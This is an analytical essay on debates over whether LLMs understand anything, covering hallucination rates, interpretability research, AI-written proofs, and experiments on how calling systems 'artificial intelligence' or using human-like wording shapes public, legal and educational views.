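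OpenAI's announcement of the study shows how much declining to answer can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, although it gave slightly fewer correct answers. Nardelli's articles of early 2026 also use hallucination rates as evidence of the systems' limits. Such a rate depends on the model, the test and the policy on guessing, so it provides little evidence of what the technology must always do.

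### Planning a rhyme

Attardi also replied that the label "next-token predictor" describes only the surface. In *Re*, he described research at Anthropic on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next token. The researchers train one model to describe these numbers in ordinary language and another to reconstruct them from the description alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description captured some of the information in the numbers. In one example, a model writing a rhyming poem had chosen the rhyme word well before the end of the line.

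This is evidence against the idea that an LLM only works out which word usually comes next. Developers train it to predict the next token, but its calculation can include preparation for later ones. The method has limits, since a description can be good enough for a reconstruction and still be partly wrong. Planning a rhyme also doesn't show that the model understands the poem.

Tesio said it was disinformation for Anthropic to describe the activations as Claude's "thoughts". In Tesio's view, studying them might explain *how* a program computed an output but never *why*, because the output has no meaning. Tesio preferred to describe an LLM as a lossy compressed archive, a store of text that has lost some detail, as a compressed photograph has. A prompt retrieves an approximation of some nearby passage. When Attardi (2026) posted an article by the machine-learning researcher Nello Cristianini,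 who thinks the next-word explanation is inadequate, Tesio repeated the archive account and argued that it was also the simplest.

Simplicity only helps if the theory fits what the systems do. Tesio had asked Attardi for a couple of reproducible examples of results that no one could get by reorganising information in the data. Attardi offered, among other things, a note by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. In *Re*, Nardelli dismissed the note as an opinion piece by a highly respected figure. Three days later they were still asking for the counterexamples.

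In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) asks how to divide all the links of each network in a certain family into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. He had worked on the problem for several weeks. Claude produced a construction for the networks of odd size, and Knuth proved that it works. Anyone with enough mathematics can check the proof, whatever they think of Knuth's enthusiasm.

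### The proofs of autumn 2026

Much larger results followed within months. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on 8 September. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

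In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described another such result, the proof that VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Fast methods exist for the determinant. The permanent has almost the same formula, without the minus signs, but the new proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

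Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. This meets most of Tesio's request, because outsiders can run the check as often as they like, even though they can't easily repeat the discovery. Nardelli traced the machines' apparent intelligence to generous readers, but the result of this check doesn't depend on one. The proofs also can't have been retrieved from an archive, lossy or not, because nobody had put them into one.

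Nardelli could reply that a proof only rearranges axioms, definitions and known techniques, all of which were in the training data. The reply is correct in that sense, but every proof by a human mathematician also rearranges axioms, definitions and known techniques. If "reorganising information already present in the data" includes the first proof of a theorem that experts had failed to prove for over forty years, the phrase no longer describes a limitation.

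The proofs also count against what Nardelli wrote about reasoning early in 2026. It is hard to see how a system that couldn't represent abstract concepts could prove VP ≠ VNP. His other complaint, that even the newest "reasoning" models often reason badly, may still be true of many everyday tasks, since success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

One of Nardelli's predictions has proved more accurate. In February, Nardelli (2026) expected that major leaps in quality would require combining generative systems with symbolic ones, which work by explicit rules, and thought it far from clear when this would happen. A generative system that submits its proofs to Lean, a symbolic system, and revises the ones that fail is such a combination. Lean provides the independent means of verification that the letter's promoters said was missing. But it can check only statements that someone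 can express formally, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Hurricanes and novels

Nardelli had already made an exception for mathematics on 7 May, months before these results. They wrote that a textual description can be enough for understanding reality in mathematics, because mathematics needs no physical support. In the rest of science, they argued, reality is always the final test. For example, a simulated hurricane doesn't make you wet and a simulated fire doesn't burn you. They added that someone who has read every novel but never felt love, hate, happiness or sadness understands nothing of the world.

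These proofs, and any further ones, show what a system can do with symbols. They therefore do not refute Nardelli's argument, which is about what the system lacks because it has no body or feelings.

The hurricane example can't settle whether AI systems understand. The philosopher John Searle used much the same comparison in 1980, and the usual answer is that simulating something sometimes reproduces it. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like addition or more like rain. Attardi replied that nobody claims an AI model is identical with the phenomena it deals with, and that the formulas of physics put satellites into orbit without resembling them.

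The point about novels is more persuasive, at least for emotions. A person who has never grieved seems to be missing something about grief that no description supplies. "Nothing of the world" goes too far, though, since that person might still know a great deal about grief, including what tends to help. Nardelli connects the point to therapy chatbots, which Nardelli considers the most delicate and dangerous application. They may be dangerous, but a chatbot could harm patients by flattering them or missing an emergency, and better design might fix either fault without giving the machine feelings.

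### Work, code and learning

Nardelli also supported their view with figures about work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This was a good reason to be cautious about replacing freelancers with AI agents at the time, but the result covers only the agents of October 2025 and doesn't establish the limits of the technology.

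The share of code that AI writes has changed quickly. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Anthropic sells the tool and its staff are unusually good at using it, so other companies may be far behind. Its engineers still direct and review the work, which fits Nardelli's advice to use the systems in areas the user has already mastered, but a share this large is hard to describe as help with routine tasks only.

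Nardelli also claims that the systems can't learn from experience as an ordinary worker does and adapt only to changes that their designers anticipated. The claim about learning is largely true of an LLM in ordinary use, because conversations don't alter its parameters. Developers can add software that saves notes and supplies them again later, which helps the model use earlier information but doesn't change the model itself. The claim about adapting is too strong. Nobody at Anthropic had anticipated Knuth's problem, and Claude reached the construction after about thirty attempts, changing its approach as earlier ones failed. Knuth also records that his friend Filip Stappers, who ran the sessions, had to restart the program after errors and keep reminding it to write down its progress. When Stappers moved on to networks of even size, Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write and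 run its test programs correctly.

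## Whether the words mislead the public, policymakers and schools

The name "artificial intelligence" could mislead people about AI systems, however capable they are. Nardelli thinks it does so by leading people to credit the systems with qualities they lack, making it seem more acceptable to hand political decisions to machines, and encouraging people to treat AI as separate from informatics, which affects what schools teach.

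In his two articles on terminology from February 2024, Nardelli supports these claims with argument and analogy, not surveys or experiments. In the earlier article, he mainly blames "our human nature", which would stay the same if AI were renamed. The question is therefore how much the words add to the misunderstanding.

Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on this question, but the experiments varied different things. Some changed the name given to a system, some the wording of a longer description, and some the way a chatbot talked. Only the first kind tests Nardelli's claim directly.

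### What people call the system

The closest test comes from Langer and colleagues (2022), in *It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* They ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, using different terms for decision-making software, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence".

The term "artificial intelligence" made people see the software as more human-like, as Nardelli would predict, but it didn't raise their ratings of how well the software would perform compared with a person. The result therefore supports Nardelli if his concern is that people imagine something like a human being, but not if it is that they overestimate what the product can do. His phrase "far more capabilities than they actually possess" suggests that his concern is overestimation.

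In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) kept the term "AI" and varied only the adjective, giving 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by stories about driver-assistance systems. Philosophers who object to trusting machines prefer "reliable", because trust seems to presuppose good will. The adjective made almost no difference to how much people blamed the system (3.50 against 3.52 on a five-point scale) or to how confident they felt about using it. People who read about "trustworthy" AI rated it as more benevolent and easier to use. But Dorsch and Deroy had predicted lower benevolence, and they compared thirteen outcomes, so I put little weight on those two differences.

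None of these experiments tested "mechanical intelligence", the term Nardelli proposes, though such a test would be cheap to run.

### How people describe it

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked whether anthropomorphic descriptions make people trust a product more. Like Nardelli, they dislike the term "artificial intelligence", and they write "probabilistic automation" instead. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two drones, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. Each of the 954 participants saw an anthropomorphic description of one product in a pair and a plain description of the other, and chose the product they would trust more.

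For personal use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The type of product seemed to matter more. People tended to prefer the human-like wording for recommender systems and personal assistants, while in the first of the two studies they preferred the plain wording for drones. Words that portray a machine as thinking or knowing seemed to have an effect in that study, but the effect largely disappeared when Inie and colleagues applied those words to other products.

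One weakness of the design is that participants had to pick one product even if they trusted neither, and several commented that they had chosen the lesser of two evils. Trust is also not quite Nardelli's subject, since someone might believe that a machine understands them perfectly and trust it less for that reason.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured a wider range of opinions and used much longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version stated that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants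 answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

When Hou and colleagues pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For LLMs alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly supported an effect on whether people expect AI to match human teachers.

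This null result could mean only that reading a few pages doesn't change people's minds, so the researchers gave another 97 people unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Those readers had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society afterwards. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though some of that change could be because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading. A text's claims about AI seem to affect readers more than its use of human verbs does, at least over an hour or so. Years of reading headlines with such verbs might still have an effect.

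The plain articles still used the term "AI", so even a perfect null result here would not refute Nardelli's objection to the name itself.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that how LLMs are presented can affect what people believe about them. In November 2024 they showed three groups of Americans without a background in computing a video of under five minutes, which presented LLMs as machines to one group, as tools to another and as companions to the third. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

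People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 for everyone else. The gap was about half a point for both cognitive and emotional capacities, with no gap for physical ones such as tiredness. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later in a new sample of 604 people. So a message about AI can lead people to attribute more of a mind to it. But the companion video made a case for LLMs as social partners rather than just swapping one word for another, so this too may be an effect of content.

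For Nardelli, the machine video is the more interesting one, because it explained how an LLM generates text. It did not lower people's ratings of mental capacities compared with no video, but it did seem to make them more careful. In the second study, participants answered eight difficult factual questions using prepared answers from a fictional LLM. Some of these answers contained contradictions, such as that people can dive at a sunken city and that the authorities have banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video accepted 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. Overall, they relied on the LLM about as much as everyone else did.

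The benefit was small and came from an explanation rather than a name. Nardelli could still welcome it, because the explanation is similar to what they would want a teacher to give.

Italian wording is less well studied. In *Measuring Anthropomorphism in Italian Specialized Language on AI*, Resi (2026) looked at 30 articles published between 2021 and 2025, mostly from newspapers, science journalism and organisations that work with AI. Resi adapted a measure called AnthroScore. A program hides a term such as *algoritmo* and a language model estimates how likely a human pronoun ("he", "she") or a non-human one ("it", "this") would be in its place. The score is

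A = log(P_human / P_non-human),

so a positive score means that the sentence treats the algorithm more like a person. "The algorithm chooses a psychologist suitable for you" scores high, while a version in which the selection happens "based on an algorithm" scores low.

Resi reports a relatively high degree of anthropomorphism in these texts. But the measure misses cues such as quotation marks around "reasons", which show that a word isn't meant literally. It also measures what Italians write about AI, not what their readers believe afterwards. Italian readers could be more or less susceptible than American ones.

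### How the chatbot behaves

People who use a chatbot every day probably read more of what it writes than of what others write about it. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied 3,500 people in ten countries, not including Italy. In their first study, 1,100 people talked with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told participants that they were talking to a chatbot and instructed GPT-4o not to pretend to be human. Even so, 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent and 75% as conscious.

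The questions behind those figures may have prompted some of the answers. When the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. People more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

In the second study, with 2,400 people, the researchers varied the chatbot's manner. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, informal language, varied response times and a warm, curious tone. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the plainest version, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. In a game where they could entrust points to the chatbot, the average amounts were nearly identical, though people wrote more to the human-like one. The effects varied by country.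 Brazilians reported more trust in AI after the most human-like version, and Japanese participants reported less after one of the human-like versions, but each comparison rests on about 100 people per version.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) also found that people's trust in a chatbot depends much more on how good its answers seem than on how friendly it is. Moving from the least to the most competent chatbot raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6.

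Schimmelpfennig and colleagues didn't vary the name, so their results can't show that it has no influence. The results do fit De Santis and Rizzi's proposed explanation that people see a mind in these systems because the systems are fluent.

### Handing decisions to machines

Nardelli argues that machines should not make political decisions, and that the name "artificial intelligence" makes people more willing to let them. These are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse.

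In *Strolling through informatics #18*, Nardelli argues that no single way of making decisions for a society is best. Every community has conflicting needs, and the job of politics is to find a synthesis between them. Nardelli argues that this synthesis can't ignore our being human, so only the embodied intelligence of people is suited to it. In Nardelli's view, cognitive machines should remain "powerful personal assistants" that take over routine intellectual work, and people should always make the final decision when it has significant consequences for others.

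I find the point about conflicting needs convincing, and it would hold however capable machines became. If a town must choose between a road and a park, a better traffic forecast doesn't settle how much the park is worth. The point about embodiment is weaker, because a dictator has a body, emotions and a social life, yet dictatorship is still undemocratic. The dictator lacks a mandate that other people can withdraw. Nardelli would do better to base the argument on the need for such a mandate, because then it wouldn't depend on machines lacking any particular trait.

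It would also make the conclusion less absolute. Parliaments already delegate decisions to central banks and regulators, and can change the rules or take those powers back. Delegating a decision to a machine might be unwise, but it isn't necessarily undemocratic if voters can reverse it. The danger is greater when nobody can tell who made the decision, or when reversing it depends on a supplier.

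Nardelli notes that the dominant technology firms have larger revenues than many states, and considers it "not entirely far-fetched" that they want to extend their influence by having machines take over public decisions. They would certainly profit from selling the machines, which gives them a motive but isn't evidence of a plan. They would make the same profit if the technology weren't called "artificial intelligence".

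The closest evidence suggests that the name "artificial intelligence" makes people less willing to delegate. Langer and colleagues found that people trusted software less to evaluate employees when the researchers called it "artificial intelligence" than when they called it an "algorithm", so "algorithm" may be the better word for selling such a system. Evaluating employees is different from governing a country, but it is the kind of judgement about people that Nardelli wants humans to keep making.

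### Wording in policy and law

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (Brookings, 2026) argues that a policy stating that "AI makes a decision" does not distinguish a program's output from somebody's choice to act on it. The phrase leaves out the people who select the data, set the threshold and decide where to use the system. It is also harder to hold a supplier to a contract for a system able to "see an apple" than to one that specifies the images, the required accuracy and the tolerable errors.

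Brookings therefore recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank", and would keep "decide" for people and institutions. A law could replace "AI verifies identity" with wording that names the contractor who runs a face-matching program and the developer who trained it. This advice is sensible and easy to follow. But Brookings doesn't give a case in which a court or regulator excused anyone from responsibility because of a human-like verb, and it acknowledges that many American state laws already name who must test and monitor a system.

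The experiments don't show the effect among ordinary people either. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, and human-like wording made no substantial difference to their rankings. The advice to avoid such wording could still be right for judges and procurement officers, because they work with exact wording and survey participants don't.

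Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not use the word "intelligence", so if legislators replaced "artificial intelligence" with "mechanical intelligence" throughout the Act, the same products would fall under the same rules.

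The definition depends on "infers", a fairly human verb. The Act's preamble uses it to exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Nardelli's "cognitive machines" include those programs, and the argument about delegation applies to them too. A town could use a simple hand-written formula to refuse someone a benefit, and the refusal would be as automatic as one from a trained model. The category "AI" may do some harm here by drawing attention away from ordinary software, though that problem has nothing to do with people imagining a human mind.

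Italy's AI law of September 2025, Law 132, adopts the European definition of AI by reference. It also reserves for judges all decisions on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. In public administration, it allows AI only as support and leaves the human official solely responsible. Italian legislators used the term Nardelli objects to and still adopted a principle very close to his. However, the law's wording can't prevent a busy official from approving whatever an AI system recommends.

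### Informatics in schools

If AI is a branch of informatics, as Nardelli holds, pupils first need some grasp of what programs and data are and how a machine carries out instructions. Nardelli writes that nobody can understand the role of informatics systems in society without understanding how a cognitive machine differs from a person. Pupils who learn only to use this year's chatbot may find that next year's works differently.

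There is a good case for teaching informatics, but it is harder to show that the name "artificial intelligence" hinders it. Nardelli's own account suggests that the name has also helped. In 2020, Nardelli told the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence that the AI boom "was finally making everyone realize the importance of informatics". A ministry might well fund lessons on AI even if it wouldn't fund them on algorithms.

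Italian schools teach some informatics, but provision is uneven and was so long before ChatGPT. Since a 2010 reform, informatics has been a separate subject in the applied-sciences version of the scientific *liceo*, the academic upper secondary school, and a specialism in technical institutes. Many other students of that age study it only as part of mathematics, or not at all. The new national guidelines for primary and lower secondary schools, which apply from the 2026–27 school year, also include some informatics.

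The education ministry's 2025 guidelines on AI mostly cover how schools should introduce AI tools, with advice on risks, data protection and human supervision. A school could follow most of this advice without teaching pupils how a program works, which fits Nardelli's complaint that institutions handle AI separately from informatics. But teachers and pupils already use these tools, so schools would need rules for them whatever they were called.

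The machine video gives some support to the idea that explaining how LLMs work helps people use them carefully. But it was short and required no programming, so it also supports teaching brief lessons on AI by themselves. To show that informatics should come first, researchers would have to compare pupils who had studied it with pupils who had spent the same hours on AI alone.

The content of the informatics lessons would matter too. Students who spend a year writing sorting programs could conclude that a computer does only what someone explicitly programmed it to do, which doesn't describe an LLM well.

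### Too little credit

A plain name can also mislead people. Langer and colleagues found that terms such as "statistical model" lowered people's ratings of a system's competence. They asked about systems in general terms, so there was no correct rating to compare these with, and the lower ratings may sometimes be more accurate. But AI systems have now proved theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades, so a name that makes them sound feeble would leave people unprepared for what they can do, including the harm they can cause. "Mechanical intelligence" might have this effect, or the word "intelligence" might prevent it.

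Plain terms don't always make a system less attractive. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which participants consistently preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". In an experiment from *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched identical behaviour under two labels. They attributed more confidence to the agent when they believed it was a computer algorithm (57 on average) than when they believed it was a person (48). The plain term "algorithm" didn't stop them from attributing a mental state, confidence, to the agent.

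The machine video did more than any change of name in these experiments. It seems to have avoided both mistakes fairly well, and its viewers felt more confident about using LLMs than people who saw no video.

Valerio Capraro, one of the first signatories of the open letter, has the opposite worry. He fears that we may be "beginning to attribute too little mind to humans", with consequences for work, education and health care. In a paper whose abstract Nardelli (2026) shared on the Nexa list, Capraro uses "LLMorphism" for the biased belief that human thought works like an LLM. Because LLMs can talk like us, people may infer that we think like them, and they can readily express that idea in the vocabulary of LLMs.

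The abstract sets out a hypothesis and reports no measurements. The hypothesis connects with Nardelli's 2024 claim that badly understood systems could lead to people being treated as "mere things". Renaming the machines wouldn't obviously help with this, because someone who already thinks of the mind as a text predictor could accept the term "mechanical intelligence" and apply it to people too.
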